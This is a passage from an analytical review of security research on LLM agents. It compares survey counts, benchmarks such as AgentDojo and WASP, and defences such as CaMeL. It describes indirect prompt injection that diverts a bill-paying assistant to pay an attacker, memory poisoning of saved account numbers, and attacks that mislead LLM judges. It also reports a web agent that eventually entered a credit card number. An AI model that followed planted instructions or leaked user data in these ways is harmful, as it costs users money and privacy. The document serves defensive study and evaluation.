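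Chu added a second axis to capture such delays. The first axis divides an agent into seven layers: the underlying model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination with other agents, the ecosystem of third-party components, and governance. The second classifies harm by when it occurs: immediately, later in the same session, in a later session, or at a time not bounded by sessions, as when someone has hidden a trigger in the model's weights. The forged email belongs to the memory layer and the later-session class.

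### What researchers have studied

Ling and colleagues found that 142 of the 247 papers they surveyed covered prompt injection and 86 covered indirect prompt injection. A paper can have both labels, so the two figures cannot be added. Fewer papers covered the other threats: unsafe instructions from users (43), malicious tools (34), data theft (31), memory poisoning (24) and coordination failures between agents (14).

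About 81% of the papers covered single agents. The share covering systems with several agents rose from under 10% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, then fell to 17% in the first four months of 2026.

Shahriar and colleagues counted the channels through which attacks arrived. Of their 86 threat papers, 74 described such a channel, and 56.8% of those (42 papers) used the conversation itself, meaning the user's message or the system prompt. The closest categories in the two surveys compare as follows:

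| Channel | Ling and colleagues, of 247 papers | Shahriar and colleagues, of 74 threat papers |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 82 (33%) | 42 (57%) |
| Web pages, screens and other surroundings | 55 (22%) | 20 (27%) |
| Tool results | 54 (22%) | 24 (32%) |
| Retrieved passages | 37 (15%) | 17 (23%) |
| Messages from other agents | At least 25 (10%) | 5 (7%) |

Part of the difference in the first row comes from the surveys' inclusion criteria. Shahriar and colleagues included jailbreaks developed against ordinary chat models, and 23 of their conversation papers involve jailbreaks. Ling and colleagues excluded injection papers with no agent loop, and Baek and colleagues kept general jailbreak studies only if the attack used or affected an agent's own capabilities. The denominators also differ, because the 247 papers include defences, benchmarks and other surveys.

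The surveys broadly agree that attacks that steer an agent through text, often by way of its tools, receive the most study, followed by memory and then communication between agents. Most of the research covers single agents, which account for 71.5% of the whole collection of Shahriar and colleagues, which includes agents used for security work, and for 16 of the 22 inspectable studies.

This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent samples would be, because the surveys draw on the same literature. All four cover AgentPoison, for example. Their agreement mostly shows that different readers of the same papers find the same emphasis in them.

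### Different meanings of the same label

The surveys appear to contradict each other most sharply on planning, but both can be right because they counted different things. Ling and colleagues labelled every stage a paper dealt with and included intermediate reasoning under planning, which gave them 227 planning papers out of 247. Shahriar and colleagues recorded only the stage where the failure appeared, and found 7 planning papers among the 78 that could be classified. They treated reasoning as a separate stage, which had 54 papers.

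Even within one survey, the number of papers on a topic depends on what is counted. In the data of Ling and colleagues, memory poisoning is a threat in 24 papers, stored text is an attack surface in 25, memory safety is a research topic in 32, and memory is a relevant stage of the agent loop in 82. These counts can be used to argue either that researchers neglect memory or that they don't.

Shahriar and colleagues found no paper in which an attack entered through reflection output, which is the agent's assessment of its own work that it then reads back. They present this as the least studied attack surface.

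But outsiders cannot normally write to an agent's self-assessment directly. They have to influence it through something else, such as a document, which the scheme then records as the entry point. The survey describes one such attack, in which reworded documents made agents either check their conclusions endlessly or stop checking too soon. Ling and colleagues have no category for reflection and group an agent's working notes with its memory. The shortage of research is therefore real, but probably smaller than the zero suggests.

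### How much of the problem is new?

Shahriar and colleagues also estimated that 50.5% of threats are agent-native, meaning they exist only because of the harness. They classed 41.4% as either inherited from the base model or amplified by the harness, and found the remaining 8.1% hard to classify. These appear to be percentages of threat labels, of which a paper can have several, because no whole number of papers out of 86 gives 50.5%.

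The distinction matters because better model training might fix an inherited weakness, while an agent-native one may need a change to the harness. Jailbreaks were mostly inherited or amplified (20 of 25 labels), and injections were mostly agent-native (23 of 36).

The figure for injections depends on a debatable choice. Shahriar and colleagues class indirect injection as agent-native because a standalone model never reads the output of tools. But chat models are vulnerable to it too, as Greshake and colleagues showed with a search chatbot, so one could reasonably class the same attacks as amplified. The published percentages are consistent with about a hundred labels in total, so reclassifying those 23 would reduce the agent-native share from a half to less than a third.

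The survey also treats the amplified cases as proof that a model's safety training weakens once the model has autonomy, but classifying a threat as amplified adds no evidence for this. Testing the claim requires comparing how a model handles the same requests in chat and as an agent. The results of those comparisons are mixed. GPT-4o became far more compliant in a browser, but GPT-4.1 produced less harmful output as a coding agent.

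### Chu's gaps and theorem

Chu placed the 116 papers on the grid of seven layers and four time classes. Some papers fit more than one square, so there are 144 placements. Nine of these (6.3%) are in the six squares that combine the top three layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance) with the two slowest classes. Two of the nine belong to papers mainly about behaviour trained into the model, and Chu also counted those papers at the reasoning layer.

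The selection and coding rules affect this result in opposite directions. For 2025 and 2026, Chu included 26 less-cited preprints because they addressed sparsely covered areas, which tends to raise the number of papers counted there. But Chu assigned hard-to-place papers to the lower layer and the faster time class, which tends to reduce that number. The share stayed below 9% in a robustness test, so the shortage is probably real within this collection.

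Chu also argues that these neglected squares contain the most severe threats, and that research effort is therefore inversely related to severity. The count supports only the claim about effort. Chu's examples of severe threats are covert collusion between agents, misaligned agents, and corruption of long-term memory, but the last belongs to the memory layer, which is outside these squares. A slow attack may well be harder to detect, but that does not show that it does more damage than a fraudulent payment made today.

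The survey also contains a theorem about defences. Let Rᵢ be the kind of data in which attacks on layer i appear, such as text returned by a tool or entries in memory. Suppose that a defence d reads only Rᵢ, that an attack a places its content only in Rⱼ, and that the two kinds of data have nothing in common. Then

Pr(detection of a with d in place) = Pr(detection of a without d)

The proof is that a defence cannot react to an attack if it receives the same input with or without the attack. This is valid, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. The forged account number reaches the assistant as a tool result before it becomes a memory entry, so a check on tool results could stop the attack before it reached memory. The theorem is a useful reminder to ask what input each defence receives, but it doesn't show that a check at one layer never protects another.

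Chu also attributes every attack at the tool layer, across 27 placements, to one root cause: the agent treats tool output as trustworthy although it comes from the least trusted source. This explanation fits indirect injection well and is close to what Ling and colleagues call data-control ambiguity, but it fits other attacks on tools less well. In the flaws that AgentFuzz found, the attacker was the agent's own user, and ordinary code lacked an input check.

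Chu goes too far in concluding that any tool-layer defence without trust labels treats only symptoms. A payment limit set at the bank contains the damage from a forged bill without any label, and work by Ye and colleagues on role confusion suggests that a text's style can sway models even when its label is correct.

### How reliable are the data?

Preprints make up 68% of the papers that Ling and colleagues collected, including 47 of the 66 on attacks and 48 of the 64 on defences. Ling and colleagues warn that the preprints' claims and experiments may change before publication. Even basic figures can change, as the number of test cases in MCPTox did between versions of the paper.

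Publication at a conference doesn't guarantee that a paper's figures are reliable either. AgentPoison appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but its figure for final harm may include the agent's ordinary mistakes. Surveys can also make it unclear what such figures measure. Chu reports a success rate above 80% for AgentPoison, which matches how often the agent retrieved only poisoned records, not how often harm followed. Shahriar and colleagues give both rates.

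The surveys also do not show how closely their counts would match those of another careful reader who labelled the same papers. Reviewers normally test a labelling scheme by having two people apply it separately to the same papers and measuring how often they agree. Ling and colleagues did not keep separate records for each coder, so they report no agreement statistics, and Chu labelled every paper alone.

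Labelling errors affect some comparisons more than others. If a third of the 142 prompt injection labels were wrong, about 95 would remain, still roughly four times the number for memory poisoning (24). But the difference between memory poisoning and data theft (31) could easily disappear if a second person labelled the papers. Counts that depend on the blurred boundary between planning and decision are even less reliable.

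Some of the paper counts in two of the surveys don't add up. Ling and colleagues report that they checked 275 papers in detail and excluded 25, which leaves 250, but their table gives 251. Merging four duplicates then brings 251 to the final 247. Their list of venues adds up to 248 and includes one conference twice. Chu's text gives 44 papers from January 2025 onwards, while the yearly totals give 53. The discrepancies in Ling are too small to affect any conclusion, but the one in Chu is a reason not to rely on that survey's trend over time.

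Finally, the search method affects which work a survey includes. Ling and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to suggest papers their keywords had missed and checked each suggestion by hand. They acknowledge that the suggestions may have been skewed towards well-known benchmarks and popular terms. Chu notes that academic searches miss most company advisories, reports from professional testers and talks at hacker conferences, where practical attacks may appear first.

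### Why attention is not risk

To estimate the risk from one kind of attack, the owner of the bill-paying assistant would need something like this:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × share that succeed × average damage

The number of papers is not one of the three factors. A published success rate is evidence about the second factor, but only for the model, harness and attack tested. Surveys of the research contain almost nothing about the other two.

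A threat that receives less research attention can still carry more risk, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 emails with planted instructions a year, one in a thousand works, and each success costs 84 euros. The expected annual loss is 84 euros. Suppose also that five attempts a year try to poison the assistant's memory by changing a saved account number, one in ten works, and the user loses 1,000 euros each time before noticing. The expected annual loss is then 500 euros. Memory poisoning would then be the more expensive threat, although it has about a sixth as many papers.

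Researchers also choose topics for convenience. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that so many studies test attacks on the conversation because these require no tools, lasting memory or second agent. Ling and colleagues found 93 papers on web browsing and 63 on software engineering, but 34 on finance and 28 each on healthcare and robots, where a failure could do more harm. They therefore separate a topic's popularity, which their counts measure, from the strength of the evidence on it and its importance in deployment.

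An attack's popularity among researchers has some relation to its risk, because an attack that is easy for a researcher to carry out is probably easy for a criminal too. But heavy research can lead developers to fix a problem, so a well-studied attack may become less dangerous than a neglected one. Without data on real attacks, the counts cannot show which effect is stronger.

Of the 77 threat papers that specify the attacker's access, 51.9% assume an attacker who can only query the model and 27.3% assume one with no access to the model at all. These papers establish that an attacker does not need to see a model's weights. Shahriar and colleagues also take the success of such attacks as a sign that agents are fragile by default. But researchers who introduce an attack usually publish one that works, so these papers cannot show what share of real attackers' attempts would fail.

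### What can a reader rely on?

The research shows most reliably that attacks on LLM agents can work through web pages, tool results, stored memories and messages between agents. A large share of the papers are preprints, but this does little to weaken the conclusion, because several groups have demonstrated the main types of attack separately. The reported success rates are much less reliable. For example, MINJA's success rate fell sharply when Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack on a memory that already held correct records.

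The finding that research concentrates on prompt injection and single agents is also well supported. The gaps are large and appear under different rules for selecting studies, so no plausible amount of mislabelling would reverse them. Evidence about long-lived memory and teams of agents is therefore thinner, but this does not show whether they are safer or more dangerous. Baek and colleagues limit their claims about gaps to the studies they selected, because a paper that released no code or data may still contain good experiments.

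Surveys cannot yet rank agent designs by security because studies test them against different attackers. Agents arranged in a chain were especially vulnerable when an attacker altered the messages between them. But in MAMA, a test in which one agent tries to extract private data from another, chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked least. These results do not conflict, because the attackers had different powers and goals.

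The owner of the bill-paying assistant can best use the surveys as a checklist. For each entry point they list, the owner can ask who could write to that channel in this assistant and what the assistant could then do. If strangers can reach a channel that few papers cover, the owner has less published evidence to go on and more reason to test that channel.

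## What do agent security benchmarks measure, and what do they leave out?

Testing one of the assistant's channels requires a task, an attack on that task and a way to tell whether the attack worked. A benchmark supplies many such tests, so researchers can run the same ones on different agents. The scores depend heavily on how the benchmark's builders designed the tasks, the attacks and the checks for success.

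### One test case

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the agent security benchmark that researchers reuse most often. One of its tasks is to pay a bill, so it shows fairly directly what testing the bill-paying assistant would involve.

The test simulates a bank as a set of data objects in a program, with invented accounts, transactions and files. The agent has 11 tools for reading or changing them. The user asks the agent to pay the bill in a text file. The attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

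Researchers plant the text where an outsider could plausibly have written something, in this case inside the bill. Each user task comes with a list of tool calls that would solve it, which helps researchers put the text in data that the agent will read.

When the agent stops, two short programs check the result. One checks whether the agent paid the bill correctly, and the other whether it sent money to the attacker. There are four possible outcomes:

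| What the agent did | Counts towards utility under attack | Counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only the bill | Yes | No |
| Paid the bill and the attacker | No | Yes |
| Paid only the attacker | No | Yes |
| Paid nobody | No | No |

The second row depends on AgentDojo's definition of utility under attack, which requires the agent to solve the user's task without any harmful side effects. Some other benchmarks would still give the agent credit for paying the bill.

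### From single cases to a score

The first version of AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals in four environments: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each security case pairs a user task with an attacker goal from the same environment:

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 cases

Three measures summarise the results:

benign utility = user tasks solved with no attack present ÷ all user tasks

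utility under attack = cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects ÷ all cases

attack success rate (ASR) = cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal ÷ all cases

In AgentDojo, no case can count towards both of the last two measures, so they add up to at most 100%. In the remaining cases, the agent neither solved the user's task safely nor achieved the attacker's goal. An agent that does nothing has a perfect ASR of zero, but its utility is also zero.

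Every security case contains an attack, usually in text that the agent has to read. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore estimates how often an attack works once the agent encounters it, but does not measure how often the agent would encounter one.

An overall attack success rate also depends on the mix of cases. Workspace tasks make up 38% of AgentDojo's cases and Slack tasks only 17%. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, attacks succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, probably because the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned. Attacks never fully achieved one travel goal, which required two unrelated harmful actions. An assistant that reads public web pages and posts to colleagues is much more like the Slack cases than the average case.

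Success rates also depend on how the attack is worded. Against GPT-4o, the standard attack text succeeded in 47.7% of cases, but the rate fell to 23.2% when the text addressed the user by the wrong name. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks. The benchmark has also grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations of tasks and attacker goals. Two AgentDojo scores are thus comparable only if they come from the same version and the same attack.

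### What other benchmarks test

InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024) has 1,054 cases, more than the first version of AgentDojo, but each case is much simpler. The benchmark gives the model a single tool result that already contains the attack and measures how the model reacts. The model doesn't have to decide which tools to call or complete a longer task. This makes InjecAgent useful for comparing models, but it can't show whether an agent would have made the tool call that returned the attack.

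The 1,054 cases come from combining 17 user tools with 62 attacker tools. Many cases share the same parts, so the attacks are less varied than 1,054 independent cases would be.

Fu, Yuan and Wang (2025), in *RAS-Eval*, multiplied cases much further. They wrote 58 groups of attack templates for 29 tools and combined them across 80 tasks to get 3,802 attack tasks. A task that calls n tools can produce up to

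2²ⁿ − 1

attack tasks, which means 3 for a task with one tool and 63 for a task with three. The overall ASR can therefore depend mostly on the longer tasks, even if most of the work an agent does is short. Fu and colleagues reported an ASR of 85.65%, but they ran the attacks on only one model, GLM4-Flash. In some of the attacks, the benchmark itself replaces a tool's output, and the attack counts as successful if the agent called the tool and its output contained what the attacker wanted. The rate may therefore partly measure whether the agent called the right tool.

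Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers more kinds of attack, including memory poisoning and backdoors. Fu and colleagues list it as having 50 test cases, 20 simulated tools and 400 attacks. But ASB often assumes the attacker has access to the user's information and prompts, so its results don't measure the risk from a stranger who has only the user's email address.

Shahriar and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 84.30% across 13 models for Agent Security Bench (ASB). They report the same average for a study of attacks that hijack an agent's planned actions. The two figures measure different events in different sets of cases, so they aren't comparable even though they match.

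*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) tests web agents on working copies of the code-sharing site GitLab and a forum similar to Reddit. The attacker can post issues or comments but cannot change the page's layout or other people's posts. The 21 attacker goals include changing the email address on the user's account and gaining access to a code project. Each goal is tested with two user tasks and two formats of planted text, for a total of 84 cases.

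### Starting an attack and finishing it

WASP reports two attack success rates. The intermediate rate counts agents that the attack diverted from the user's task, even if they did not achieve the attacker's goal. The end-to-end rate counts only those that did. Both rates were highest for an agent running OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, in a simple tool-calling harness.

In every 100 cases, the agent started on the attacker's goal in about 86, finished it in about 17, and completed the user's task in about 70. Since 86 and 70 add up to 156, the agent must have both started on the attacker's goal and completed the user's task in at least about 56 cases.

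The 86% figure alone exaggerates the damage, because it includes agents that opened a settings page when the planted text told them to, then changed nothing and returned to their task. Many other agents tried to obey and failed, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence", so the 17% figure alone overstates how well the agents resisted attacks.

The end-to-end rate can be misleading. In the tool-calling harness, GPT-4o-mini started on the attacker's goal in 54% of cases but never finished, so its end-to-end rate was zero. It also completed only 30% of the user's tasks, which were deliberately easy.

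A change in the harness can also affect the two rates differently. When the researchers moved o1's standing instructions from the system role to the developer role, the intermediate rate fell from 86% to 58%, but the end-to-end rate barely changed, from 17% to 15%. Someone comparing the two harnesses would see a large improvement or almost none, depending on which rate the paper reported.

Later papers do not always distinguish between starting the attacker's task and completing it. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP as showing "attack success rates between 16% and 86%", without explaining that the upper figure counts agents that only started the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also counts an attack as successful if the agent is diverted, but states this openly and does so out of caution.

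### Why low completion may not last

If every agent that finishes an attack also counts as having started it, the two rates have a simple relationship:

P(finished) = P(started) × P(finished, if started)

For o1 in WASP, this is roughly 17% = 86% × 19%. The 19% depends largely on the agent's skill, because an agent that struggles to find the right menu for its user will also struggle to find it for an attacker. On ordinary tasks from the same two sites, o1 completed only 21%, though the researchers had not chosen those tasks for being easy.

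Agents have become much better at such tasks since then. If an agent started pursuing the attacker's goal as often as o1 did but finished 90% of what it started, attacks would succeed in about 77% of cases. If it started in only 10% of cases, attacks would succeed in 9%, and greater skill could raise that to at most 10%.

The later tests by Liao and colleagues, described earlier, show both effects. Claude Opus 4.5's greater skill also helped the attacker, while Opus 4.6 recognised more of the attacks.

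An attack can fail because the agent resists it or because the agent lacks the skill to carry out the attacker's goal. Benchmarks can distinguish these cases in several ways. AgentDojo, for example, can give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, with no planted text. If the agent fails to achieve the goal even then, its failure to do so under attack is not evidence of resistance.

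*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) instead varies how much work the planted instruction requires. The agent can carry out the easiest instructions on the page it is already on, while the hardest require several steps of navigation. An agent that follows the easy instructions but not the hard ones probably lacks the skill to carry out the hard ones.

WASP's rates can also be low because the agent never reads the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can complete one of WASP's user tasks, posting a fixed comment on an issue, without reading the description that contains the planted text. The rates can also be higher because WASP's main results assume an attacker who knows what the user asked for. When the attack used generic text instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose system prompt warned about injections, started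 following the attacker's instructions in 32% of cases, down from 50%, and never completed the attacker's task.

### What researchers report

Ling and colleagues counted the measures that appear in their 247 papers. A paper can use several.

| Measure | Papers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 129 | Lost usefulness, delayed harm and the cost of defences |
| Success rate on tasks | 59 | Whether the agent also did something harmful |
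| Utility | 22 | Specific security failures |
| False positive rate | 13 | Attacks that a detector lets through |
| Latency (the delay a defence adds) | 8 | Whether the defence works |
| Cost | 7 | Whether the expense buys any protection |

The figure of 22 probably understates how many papers measured usefulness, because some of the 59 that report a task success rate measured it under another name. The collection also includes surveys, which may run no experiments. Still, more than half of the papers use ASR, and only about 3% report latency or cost. The owner of the bill-paying assistant would want to know both, since a security check that delays every email or doubles the cost of running the model may not be worth having.

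Shahriar and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they asked a stricter question. Of their 86 papers on threats, 66 use ASR or something equivalent as the main result. Only 19 of those 66 also measure utility under the same attack, and only 14 papers report how much time or how many tokens the attack uses. Some of the success rates also have unusual definitions. For example, one counts an attack as successful if any of several versions of a prompt works.

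Researchers also rarely use the same tests. Shahriar and colleagues found 124 benchmarks and datasets in these papers, and 93 of them (75%) appear in only one paper. Of the other 31, only four are specifically about agent security: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and BrowserART. In the larger collection by Ling and colleagues, 30 papers use AgentDojo, 11 use InjecAgent and 4 use ASB. To compare two defences, a reader will often have to run both on the same benchmark, because the published numbers come from different tests.

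Benchmarks also cover entry points unevenly. Among 25 benchmark papers, Shahriar and colleagues found 14 that test tool responses, 9 that test the user's messages, 1 that tests persistent memory, and none that test messages between agents.

Benchmarks have begun to test attacks on memory. *AgentLAB* has 644 cases in 28 environments, and memory poisoning is one of its five types of long-running attack. MemoryDojo follows poisoned memories across many later tasks. A good score on the most popular benchmarks is still no evidence that an assistant can cope with a false account number in its notes.

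### Context resets and short runs

Most benchmarks clear the agent's context after each test so that one case can't affect the next. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but it hides any harm that appears in a later task. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that AgentDojo doesn't cover users who give an agent several tasks in a row without a reset. A benchmark that resets between tasks would record an attack as failed if it affected only the next task.

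An agent can also become less safe over the course of a single task. *Harness Matters* (2026) describes a run of Skyvern 1.0, a web agent, in which a deceptive job application form asked for a credit card number. The agent's plan included an instruction not to provide sensitive information, and at first it left the field empty. A test that ended after this first attempt would have recorded the agent as safe. But the agent didn't notice that it had submitted the form successfully, so it kept filling it in again. Over repeated attempts, it went from treating the field as unsafe to treating it as irrelevant, and finally decided that the task required the number and entered it.

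This example shows that the length of a test can affect the result, and that an ordinary mistake (missing a confirmation message) can lead to a security failure. It doesn't show how often the problem occurs, because the researchers chose it to illustrate a pattern they saw in several agents.

### Simulated tools

Simulated tools let benchmark builders test agents without moving real money, and a simulated bank can be reset before every run. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2026) argues that most earlier benchmarks fall short because they rely on simulated environments, narrow tasks or unrealistic versions of tools. Real services require logins, respond slowly, return errors and keep records after the agent has finished. A test with a simulated tool that always works cannot show what an agent does when a payment times out and the agent can't tell whether the money was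 sent.

RAS-Eval supports both real and simulated tools. Fu and colleagues report 32 kinds of failure with real execution and 16 in simulation, but these are possible combinations derived from six basic failures: leaving out a required tool, calling tools in the wrong order, calling no tools, exceeding the limit on calls, calling unnecessary tools, and a tool error during execution. Shahriar and colleagues mistakenly present the difference as evidence that real tools exposed twice as many failure modes.

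Calling no tools can only occur alone. The other five can occur in any combination, which gives

(2⁵ − 1) + 1 = 32

possible kinds of failure. Leaving out tool errors gives (2⁴ − 1) + 1 = 16, the figure for simulation. The difference therefore seems to come from a single type of failure that the simulated tools don't produce. It is a real omission, but the count doesn't show that agents failed twice as often, or in twice as many ways, when researchers ran them on real tools.

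Even a benchmark designed for realism has to simplify. In a later version of RAS-Eval, the agent uses real services for harmless actions such as checking the weather, but bank transfers and hotel bookings only change records inside the test. RAS-Eval also assumes that the user has already installed any malicious tool. This is reasonable for testing how the agent responds, but it leaves out the user's chance to avoid installing it.

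Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, and may behave more carefully than they would with a real user's account.

### Permissions and approvals

AgentDojo gives the agent every tool in its environment, whatever the task. An agent that only has to summarise last month's spending still has the tool for sending money. A real deployment might limit the agent to the tools its task requires, which can make attacks much less likely to succeed. When Debenedetti and colleagues had GPT-4o select the tools it needed before reading any outside text, the attack success rate fell to 7.5%.

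In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack. For example, an agent needs a payment tool to pay a bill, and an attacker can use the same tool to steal money. Limiting the amount or the payee might stop the theft, but a benchmark that gives the agent unrestricted payments can't measure how well such a limit would work. Its attack success rate could therefore overstate the risk for an assistant with narrow permissions and understate it for a general-purpose agent with more powerful tools.

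Security also depends on whether the user approves suspicious requests, as it did in the earlier tests of OpenAI's Operator. A benchmark without a simulated user can't measure this.

An agent that can request human approval could achieve a very low ASR by asking at every step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* therefore measures task completion against the number of times a human has to step in. Two agents might both finish 80% of their tasks safely, but one that needs fifteen approvals per task would be much more tiresome to use than one that needs a single approval. Ling and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the burden of human oversight alongside security and usefulness.

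### Who decides whether an attack worked?

AgentDojo uses ordinary code to judge each run, but many benchmarks use a language model to judge a record of the run. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists 17 benchmarks for agent safety, 14 of which use a language model as an evaluator. A language model can assess outcomes that are hard to define in code, such as whether a message is manipulative. But the record may contain the planted text, and Debenedetti and colleagues warn that an attack strong enough to mislead the agent might mislead the judge too.

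Judges also make ordinary mistakes. When OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, compared its automated judge with human annotators, the judge had F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.79, according to Shahriar and colleagues. F1 is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. WASP used GPT-4o to decide whether an agent had started on the attacker's goal (the 86% figure) and code to check whether it had finished (the 17% figure), so only the first figure depends on a model's judgement.

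The later version of RAS-Eval tested judges directly on 800 attack tasks. Fu and colleagues altered the run records in four ways: adding a false summary that presented the run as safe, adding one that presented it as unsafe, shortening the record, and removing the agent's reasoning. The last column below gives the share of security verdicts that changed after at least one alteration.

| Evaluator | Attacks counted as successful | Security verdicts that changed |
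|---|---|---|
| A language model | 70.1% | 25.4% |
| An agent | 49.0% | 40.9% |
| Rules checked by code | 84.1% | 0% |

Changing only the evaluator raised the attack success rate from 49% to 84%. The difference was especially large for attacks hidden in a tool's code, where the success rate was 10% according to the judging agent and 99% according to the rules. The zero in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because the rules check the agent's tool calls and their effects, so a false summary or missing reasoning could not have changed the result.

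Stable verdicts can also be wrong. A rule that accepts only one way of completing a task will fail an agent that completes it another way. A model wrote the 956 rules for judging ordinary task completion in RAS-Eval, and after spot checks the researchers revised 128 of them, mostly because they were too strict. *OpenAgentSafety*, which has over 350 tasks, combines rules with a language model's assessment to detect both obvious violations and subtler ones that are hard to write as rules.

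## Do defences that pass the benchmarks work on realistic tasks?

Several defences have reduced attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark to close to zero while the agent still completed many of its tasks. But AgentDojo's tasks make this fairly easy. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. A defence can therefore hold the agent to its first plan, or remove every instruction from outside text, with little effect on how many tasks the agent completes.

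The bill-paying assistant would often have to change its plan. The electricity company's email might say that the bill is on its website, and the bank might ask for a code it has just emailed to the user. A defence that makes the assistant ignore either message also stops it from paying the bill. Blocking legitimate content or actions is called over-defence.

### Four families of defence

Prompting defences change the text the model receives. "Prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after each tool result, and "spotlighting" puts markers around text from outside sources. Both are easy to add, but they work only if the model acts on the repeated request or the markers.

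Filtering defences use a separate model to inspect tool results before the agent reads them. ProtectAI's detector, PIGuard and Meta's PromptGuard2 are small classifiers that detect whether a text contains an injection. PromptArmor instead uses a large language model to find and delete the planted instruction, leaving the rest of the text.

Developers can also train the agent's own model to follow the user's instructions over those in outside text, as OpenAI did with the instruction hierarchy. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained for this purpose.

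System-level defences limit what the agent can do even if an attack fools the model. The simplest, Tool Filter, has the model choose its tools before it reads any outside text. Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules. DRIFT derives a plan and constraints from the user's request, then uses a model to judge departures from the plan.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 defences published by October 2025. Of these, 18 work on text, 7 on the model and 16 on the agent's actions.

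### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (2025) is the strictest of the well-known system-level defences. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes its parts. Applied to the electricity bill, they would work like this:

1. A planner model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the amount and account number, pay.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
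3. When the program needs a value from the email, the interpreter gives the text to a second model. This "quarantined" model has no tools and can only return the value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with a tag that records where it came from.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, also written in ordinary code, which checks the tags and allows or blocks the call.

An instruction in the email to forward the user's invoices never reaches the planner, and the program has no step that would carry it out. A false account number does get through, because the program is written to retrieve that value. Only the policy in step 5 can stop it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an address that the quarantined model extracts from an untrusted email keeps its untrusted label.

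The policy could reject every untrusted account number, but it would also reject the number on a genuine bill from a new company. The program is also limited because the planner wrote it before anyone had read the email. If the bank asks for a code, the program may have no step for fetching it.

In published results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, CaMeL allowed no successful attacks and completed about 54% of tasks, with or without attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) quotes these figures alongside its own runs of undefended GPT-4o, which completed 83% of tasks without attacks and 50% under attack. The two sets of runs are not strictly comparable, but CaMeL clearly gave up some usefulness for security, even on a benchmark that suits it.

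### AgentDyn

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn in February 2026 to test defences on tasks that an agent cannot plan in advance. It has 60 user tasks in three areas (shopping, GitHub and daily life) and 28 attacker goals. Li and colleagues paired tasks and goals as in AgentDojo:

(20 × 9) + (20 × 9) + (20 × 10) = 560 cases

The tasks take 7.1 steps on average and involve about three applications, compared with 3.49 steps and one or two applications in AgentDojo. Every task requires replanning and contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party that the agent must follow to finish. Examples include an instruction on a web page to click a link to download an electricity bill, and an email from the bank with a one-time password for a transfer of more than $500.

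The researchers tested ten defences. These are the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a model in its own right:

| Defence | Family | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI | Filtering | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
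| PIGuard | Filtering | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filtering | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Training | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | System | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | System | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | System | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | System | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

Undefended GPT-4o completed about half its tasks under attack on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, so the low utility comes mostly from the defences rather than from harder tasks.

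CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the twelve models tested, so its perfect security score means little. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to its fixed program.

A later reproduction suggests that CaMeL's software was working. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks, but it passed 13 of 28 further checks. These checks apparently gave the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary requests. Those goals are deliberately simple, and an agent can plan many of them in advance.

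### How the other defences failed

ProtectAI and PIGuard flagged helpful instructions as attacks. PromptGuard2 rarely did so, and GPT-4o with this filter completed 60% of its tasks when no attack was present. But when PromptGuard2 detects an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including anything the agent needs from it. Under attack, the agent completed only 20.8% of its tasks, and 27.2% of attacks still succeeded. In the daily-life tasks, which include paying bills, 62% of attacks succeeded, compared with 69.5% without a defence.

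A better classifier might not solve this problem. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) argues that whether an instruction is an injection depends on what the user authorised and on the system around the agent, and a classifier that receives only the text has no information about either.

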